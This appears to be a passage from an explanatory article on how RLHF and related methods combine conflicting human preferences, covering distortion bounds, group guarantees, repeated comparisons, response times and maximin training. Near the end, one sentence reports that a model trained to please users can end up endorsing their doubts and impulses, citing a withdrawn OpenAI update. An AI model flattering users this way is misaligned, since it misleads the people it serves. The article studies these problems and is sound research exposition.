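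Uneven pairing can overturn the result for plateaus. Suppose people in groups A and B from the start of this section compare 1.5 units of detail with 1, 2 with 1.5, and 2.5 with 2, but compare 3 units only with 1. The more detailed answer wins 61.6% of each half-unit comparison, a reward difference of 0.47. Three such steps put 2.5 units 1.41 above 1 unit, but the direct comparison puts 3 units only 1.05 above 1 unit. The fitted reward therefore ranks 2.5 units above 3, although group B prefers 3 and group A is indifferent. The Borda theorem does not cover this design, because which answers people see together depends on the answers themselves. A company could easily produce such data by testing small revisions against each other and a large revision only against the original.

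Shirali and colleagues looked for similar effects in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers sorted respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, and estimated each group's reward for an option from how often its members picked it. The Borda count ranked the third option first, although every group ranked it second or third. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The Borda winner changed when the researchers moderately varied how often each option served as the alternative.

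Such discrepancies also appeared in other Pew questions. The survey shows that plausible differences between groups can produce them. It is weaker evidence about how often the problem affects chatbots, because respondents were describing their own plans, not judging which option would be best for everyone.

### How pooling smooths the curve

A developer may also want to read the fitted reward as a curve, to see how quickly readers have enough. Pooling can give that curve a shape that no reader's utility has. Suppose five equally large groups have enough detail at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and each unit is worth 1 to a reader until then. Everyone's utility is a straight line followed by a plateau. If people compare only neighbouring amounts, one reward fits the data exactly:

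| Step | Readers who gain | Choose the larger amount | Rise in fitted reward | Rise in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 60% | 63.9% | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 40% | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 4 to 5 | 20% | 54.6% | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 5 to 6 | 0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |

The fitted reward shows smooth diminishing returns, as average well-being did in the income example with varied satiation points. It also stays close to average utility, so it would work well for choosing one length for everybody. The fifth unit helps one reader in five as much as the first unit did and doesn't help the rest, but a developer who took the fitted reward to describe a typical reader would think that unit helps everyone a little.

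A flat stretch in a pooled curve is as ambiguous as a flat average of well-being. If half the readers gain 1 from another unit and half lose 1, the fitted reward doesn't change, just as it wouldn't if the unit made no difference to anyone.

Comparisons between widely separated amounts can help distinguish readers who each have a smooth utility curve from readers whose curves level off at different points. If every reader had the fitted curve, 94.8% would choose 5 units over none. Across the five groups, only 90.8% do, because readers who have had enough at 1 unit choose 5 units 73.1% of the time. This difference does not appear in a dataset where people compare only similar answers.

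## How much welfare pooling loses and what can recover it

In the summarisation example above, pooled comparisons favour the medium summary, even though its average utility is 1.00 and the short and long summaries each average 1.33. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how large such losses can get. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. For the summaries, the ratio is 1.33.

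Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the utility difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a parameter β. The larger β is, the more closely choices follow utility. A reader who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. The earlier examples set β to 1, so the summaries, whose utilities run from 0 to 4, correspond to β = 4 on the new scale.

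### The loss that no method can avoid

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

however many people take part. This limit is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10.

The proof constructs a population in which nobody can identify the best answer from people's choices. At β = 5, suppose 20% of readers value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Every reader is indifferent between any two of the other answers, so those comparisons split evenly too. Yet A has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many answers, a developer who guesses will almost always choose one with an average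 utility 2.5 times lower than A's.

As in the last section, strong preferences count for too little because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens. The limit is the slope of the curve at an even split, β/4, divided by its average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1. When β is small, the curve is almost straight, so the limit is close to 1. When β is large, people choose so consistently that their choices barely show how much they care.

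The ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If every utility in the example were higher by 1, people would make the same choices, but the ratio would fall from 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 to 1.2/1.08 = 1.11. A distortion of 2.5 therefore means a loss of 60% of welfare only if an answer with utility 0 is worth nothing to the reader, which we cannot learn from comparisons.

### What RLHF and Nash learning can guarantee

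When training can move the model any distance from its starting point, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the limit above, or 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, the distortion is at least about β, or twice that limit.

Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. If readers comparing any two of the answers X, Y and Z always chose the one with the higher utility for them, majority preferences would form a cycle, and Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time. The average utility would be 2.09, about 10% less than always giving X. If readers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, X beats both others and Nash learning always gives X.

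The distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the limit, so no method that uses one comparison per person has a better worst-case guarantee. But Nash learning can still choose badly. It picks the medium summary, as RLHF does, because that summary narrowly beats both of the others.

Developers usually keep the trained model close to its starting point, which can make RLHF's worst case grow exponentially with β. Here is a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with β = 10:

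| Answer | 0.1% of readers | 99.9% of readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

Suppose C appears in the data 2,000 times as often as A or B, so nearly all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C. B wins 0.105% of its comparisons with C because a few people like it a lot, while A wins only 0.062%. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A. If the starting model hardly ever writes C, and training can do little to change that, the choice is effectively between A and B. RLHF chooses B, which has a hundredth of A's average utility. Nash learning chooses A because it uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 73% of the time.

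RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the data collection makes certain pairs appear together. Gölz and colleagues see a risk of this in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

All these figures are for populations that the researchers chose to be as bad as possible. In the last table, C has to dominate the comparisons but be almost absent from the model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model. With X, Y and Z, RLHF loses nothing. A developer can promise these bounds without knowing the population, but a typical loss may be much smaller.

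### Guarantees for every group

A method that does well on average across the population can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash learning guarantee to each group separately. The method needs only one comparison per user, but it also requires each user's group memberships, both in training and when responding to that user.

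Groups may overlap, as parents and people who work from home do. With ten groups, learning separately for every combination could mean 1,024 learning problems, each with few users. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery (a probability for each possible answer) per group. A user gets a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries, and her comparison updates each of those lotteries. With enough data, the distortion in every group is at most the limit for a whole population. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is half as large.

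The guarantee is much better when the members of a group share a favourite answer. The group's distortion then approaches 1, provided the system is allowed to give that answer every time. People with the same satiation points share a favourite, so correct labels for groups 1, 2 and 3 would let the system learn to give them X, Y and Z respectively. Average utility would be 2.8, compared with 2.33 for the best single answer.

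Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure welfare among people left out of training. They looked at six overlapping groups, including people with children and people who worked from home. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, lower than with ordinary Nash learning, because learning a single lottery raised average welfare but lowered it in several groups.

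The simulated tasters always preferred the coffee they had rated higher. The theory's guarantee doesn't cover this case, but it does apply at β = 4, where the figures were 1.09 and 1.27. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data, so groups chosen in advance might benefit less. Ratings of four coffees also don't show how much of any component is enough.

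### Asking the same person again

A developer without group labels can, as in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask each person to judge the same pair of answers several times. How consistently she chooses shows how large the utility gap between the two answers is for her, and averaging these gaps across people ranks the answers by average utility.

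Requiring estimates to stay within the permitted range of utilities can easily bias the average, because random errors for people at the edge of that range can only pull their estimates inwards. With this method, the number of repeats needed grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect.

A better method starts from a formula for the gap. If a person picks the first answer with probability p, and q = 1 − p, her gap is

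(1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …].

With d repeats, it is possible to build an estimate whose average is exactly the first d terms. One comparison gives only the first term, which is the margin in an ordinary vote. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ. The paper proves that no method can do better.

In the opening example, readers produced a 55% majority for a long answer. Three-quarters of them liked it better by 1, and the rest liked the short answer better by 5, so the true average is −0.5. With one comparison per reader, the method estimates that the long answer is better by 0.10 on average. The estimate first turns negative, which is the correct sign, at 12 repeats. Most of the remaining error comes from the readers with strong preferences. Halving the error for one of them can take about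 100 further repeats, compared with about two for a reader who likes one answer better by 1.

The method assumes that everyone has the same known β and that each repeat is a fresh, independent choice. But people remember their earlier choices. If every reader repeated her first choice, 12 repeats would contain no more information than one, and the estimate would favour the long answer again. Repeats are also hard to collect. One Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, even counting votes on different pairs. A variant randomises the number of repeats and needs only a constant number on average, but some people still have to make many.

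### What a split vote conceals

Suppose readers choose a longer answer over a shorter one exactly half the time. They may all have had enough, they may disagree about whether more is better, or they may all be careless. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall balance between two answers. They cannot reveal how much of the disagreement would last if people judged again, or how many people had no preference. Two further kinds of feedback can separate the three cases:

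| Readers | Choose the longer answer | Reverse their choice when asked again | Use a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have had enough | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half firmly want more, half firmly want less | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All have a preference but choose carelessly | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Repeating questions identifies the divided population but doesn't separate satiated readers from careless ones. Adding a "no preference" option identifies the satiated readers, but the divided and careless populations still look the same. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two methods together determine the overall balance, the lasting disagreement and the share of readers without a preference, and that neither method alone determines all three.

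When readers have lasting differences in preference, two different readers disagree more often than one reader asked twice disagrees with herself. In the last section, half the readers had enough detail at 1 unit and half wanted 3, and together they chose 2 units over 1 in 69% of comparisons. Two different readers would disagree 42.7% of the time, but one reader asked twice would disagree with herself only 35.5% of the time. If everyone shared the same mild preference for 2 units, both rates would be 42.7%.

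"No preference" answers could also show where people reach their satiation points. The five equal groups had enough detail at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. If readers chose "no preference" exactly when they were indifferent, nobody would choose it for the first unit, 20% would for the second, 40% for the third, and so on. If all readers had smooth diminishing returns instead, nobody would choose it for any unit, although the pooled choices between neighbouring amounts could be identical. A developer who records a tie as half a vote for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, and then fits a single reward cannot distinguish these cases.

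Real readers will use the option less precisely. They may choose it because the gain is too small to bother about, or because they cannot weigh detail against warmth. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that such answers can have several meanings. They tested their methods only on synthetic data that met their assumptions, so how well the option identifies satiated people remains unknown.

### Measuring how much people care

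Response times can provide similar information from a single choice. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In this model, a person's evidence fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the option with higher utility for her, at a speed equal to the difference in utility between the two options. She chooses an option when the evidence reaches the threshold on its side. Without the response times, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

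People with larger gaps decide faster, so the method gives fast choices more weight on average. In the 55% example, the model predicts that readers who dislike the long answer by 5 take less than half as long as readers who like it by 1. The faster readers' choices therefore count about 2.3 times as much, and the weighted average is the correct −0.5. Satiated readers take longest, and their choices cancel out because they choose at random.

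Echenique and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the response-time method recovers the average gap even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. They assume that everyone has the same threshold, though the method can estimate it from the data. On choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, the method did as well as a version given the threshold, while a method that used only the choices had a bias that more data did not remove. Response times are harder to interpret when people judge chatbot answers, because a three-page answer takes longer to read whatever the reader thinks of it, and a careful person may take longer than a hasty one with the same preferences. The researchers propose adjustments for both problems, but current preference datasets don't record response times.

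People can also say how much better one answer is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average rating even when people disagree. This avoids the Borda count, but the problems with rating scales discussed earlier remain, such as people reaching the top of the scale before their well-being stops rising.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) ask how much people would pay to replace one answer with another. Nearly everyone would choose correct spelling over an obvious mistake and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so choice frequencies cannot show which improvement matters more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only which answer people prefer can always find the best model, because improving the answer to one prompt may mean giving a worse answer to another.

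Five people made over 25,000 such judgements, and reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than only choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The amounts were hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. Whitfill and Slocum treat the judgements as evidence about one developer's preferences, not as a way of combining the preferences of different groups.

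Using money to combine people's preferences would require further assumptions, because a rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same gain. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This removes such differences in scale but also gives more influence to anyone whose amounts vary little. If the three groups priced every exchange between X, Y and Z at its true value, the division would give group 2 about 1.6 times the influence of group 1. X would still come first, but satiated people would gain influence merely because fewer differences matter to them.

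### Models that keep disagreement visible

Developers can also change what the reward model learns. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. A wide range is a sign that different people, or different standards of judgement, would score the answer differently. The researchers tested the method on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier. Penalising answers with uncertain scores greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred unsafe responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

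For the readers who have enough detail at 1 or 3 units, the ideal version of such a model would show a spread that grows with the amount of detail. A developer would learn from the spread that readers disagree about extra detail, but not which readers have had enough or whether those readers are on a plateau or past an ideal point. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test the method on groups with different satiation points.

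Comparisons alone don't determine how widely an answer's utility is spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which an answer's utility follows a bell curve. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A cautious rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean still ranks the answers in the same order, but we can't tell from comparisons alone whether a given spread is large.

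Fang and colleagues solve this by also asking whether an answer exceeds each of two quality thresholds. Suppose 84% of judgements put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1. A bell curve fits both figures only if its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. The thresholds resemble the cutoffs for "enough" in component-specific models, but they apply to the whole answer. In the experiments, other reward models and language models supplied the labels, so the results don't show where people would set the thresholds.

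### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward for each group and train the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. When the groups are unknown, their method alternates between estimating which group the judgements came from and refitting each group's reward. They also prove a lower bound on the error for a given group when all groups share a single reward. The bound increases as the group's share of the population falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

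Researchers built two groups from a film-review dataset. The majority wanted positive reviews and was indifferent to length, while the minority wanted concise reviews and was indifferent to how positive they were. After ordinary RLHF, GPT-2 wrote positive reviews but did not make them concise. Neither group objected to what the other wanted, so short, positive reviews could have pleased both. The researchers report that maximin training served the two groups better, and they also tested it on a larger model, Tulu2-7B.

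This is an extreme case of different satiation points, since each group needs none of one component. A separate reward for each group could also represent intermediate points if the reward function were flexible enough, but the experiment did not include such points.

Maximin ignores gains to other groups when the worst-off group is satiated. Group 2 gets 2.1 from answer Y and can never get more. An answer with 3 units each of detail and warmth would raise group 1 from 2.1 to 4.1 and group 3 from 2.1 to 6.3, but the lowest utility would still be 2.1, so maximin would score the two answers equally. Brodkey and colleagues consider their guarantee for each group stronger than a guarantee for the worst-off group alone.

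### Target sets for several groups

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine rewards with a formula that includes both the average and the minimum:

r = (α₁r₁ᵖ + α₂r₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p at most 1,

where the weights α add up to 1. With equal weights, rewards of 4 and 1 combine to 2.5 at p = 1 and 1.6 at p = −1. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the minimum, 1, and the method approaches maximin training. All groups share the same reward for each component, but each group has its own weights and its own p.

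A designer can choose a level c and treat any combination of rewards with r of at least c as good enough, rather than maximise r. These combinations form the group's target set. Training reduces the model's distance from the set, and once the model is inside, there is no distance left to reduce. With several groups, the designer can train the model towards combinations that satisfy every group or, if none exists, train it to minimise a combined measure of its distances from the groups' sets.

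This comes closest to a group-specific satiation point, since each group can have its own c. However, c is the satiation point for the combined reward, and usually not for a single component. A target set could instead require at least 1 unit of detail and 1 of warmth, which would fit group 2. Group 3 never has enough of either, so a designer would have to invent a target for it.

The targets also apply to a model's average over many answers, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Ignoring the penalty, a model that gave no warmth in half its answers and 2 units in the other half would meet a target of 1, even though half its answers would leave group 2 wanting more. Xiong and Singh say that people can supply c or developers can tune it, but they do not estimate it from evidence about when people have had enough.

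Comparisons don't determine the level of a reward, so Xiong and Singh assume that every component's reward has the same known average under some baseline model. This assumption makes the formula usable, but the choice of baseline affects which answers count as good enough.

### Separating shared and personal rewards

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and a part for her own departures from it. Both parts are weighted sums of the features that an existing reward model computes from an answer. Setting the personal parts to zero shows how much they contribute.

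On synthetic data built so that people's preferences differed, a single reward fitted to everyone predicted 52% of new choices correctly, while rewards fitted to individuals predicted 91%. The researchers then analysed two datasets of real judgements that record who made each one, Community Alignment and PRISM. In a sample of 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part of the reward was 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, but adding the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. PRISM showed no reliable gain either.

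The result could mean that people in these collections want nearly the same things, or that the method missed their differences. When the researchers added an artificial preference signal to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong difference in a dataset of that size. This test does not rule out weaker differences or differences that the features encode in another way.

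It could easily miss differences in satiation points. A weighted sum can level off at 1 unit of detail for one user and at 3 for another only if the features level off at those amounts. Even then, detecting a plateau can take hundreds of comparisons about detail alone, as calculated earlier, and a user's 225 comparisons cover many topics. Eldagla and colleagues did not plant or test satiation points.

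Simulated robots provide a more direct test of personal ideal points. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) program artificial users to prefer different running speeds and, in some cases, a particular height or energy use as well. They fit a reward to each user's comparisons and train policies to maximise these rewards. Some rewards were hard to maximise from the starting policy, even when they described the user well.

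Their method begins with the easier users and uses the resulting policies as starting points for harder ones. For instance, a robot that has learned to run at a moderate speed may be a better starting point for learning to run fast. Across their tests, average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative method. So training may fail to reach a person's ideal point even when that point is known. But the users were programs with one or two known preferences, and nobody has shown that chatbots have the same difficulty reaching a person's preferred length or warmth.

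### When everyone should get the same answer

A developer may want one shared policy even after learning that people's rewards differ. The deadline for a tax form does not depend on who asks, so someone who would prefer a later date should still be told the correct one. People may also need to know that a chatbot tells others the same facts. Asking people again can show that a disagreement lasts, but it may last because one group shares a mistake. Saravanan and colleagues do not treat all lasting disagreement as a legitimate difference in values.

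This objection applies to only some components. A system can give everyone the correct deadline while explaining it in a paragraph to one reader and in three pages to another. It could apply the same minimum for accuracy and safety to every group, as in the constrained training described earlier, and vary only the satiation points for detail and warmth. Warmth needs more care than length because a model that learns to please users can end up endorsing their doubts and impulses, as OpenAI's withdrawn update showed. A preference for more warmth should therefore not change what the answer claims.

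Brodkey and colleagues keep every group's policy close to a shared starting point by limiting its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference lottery, to 0.5 in their main experiments. Under that limit, an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time could still rise to about 22% for some group, so the developer has to forbid dangerous answers separately.

Sometimes the whole answer has to be the same for everyone, as with a public notice, but information about groups still helps. Repeats, response times and stated amounts can improve the estimate of average utility, and "no preference" answers can show which readers would lose nothing from a longer notice.
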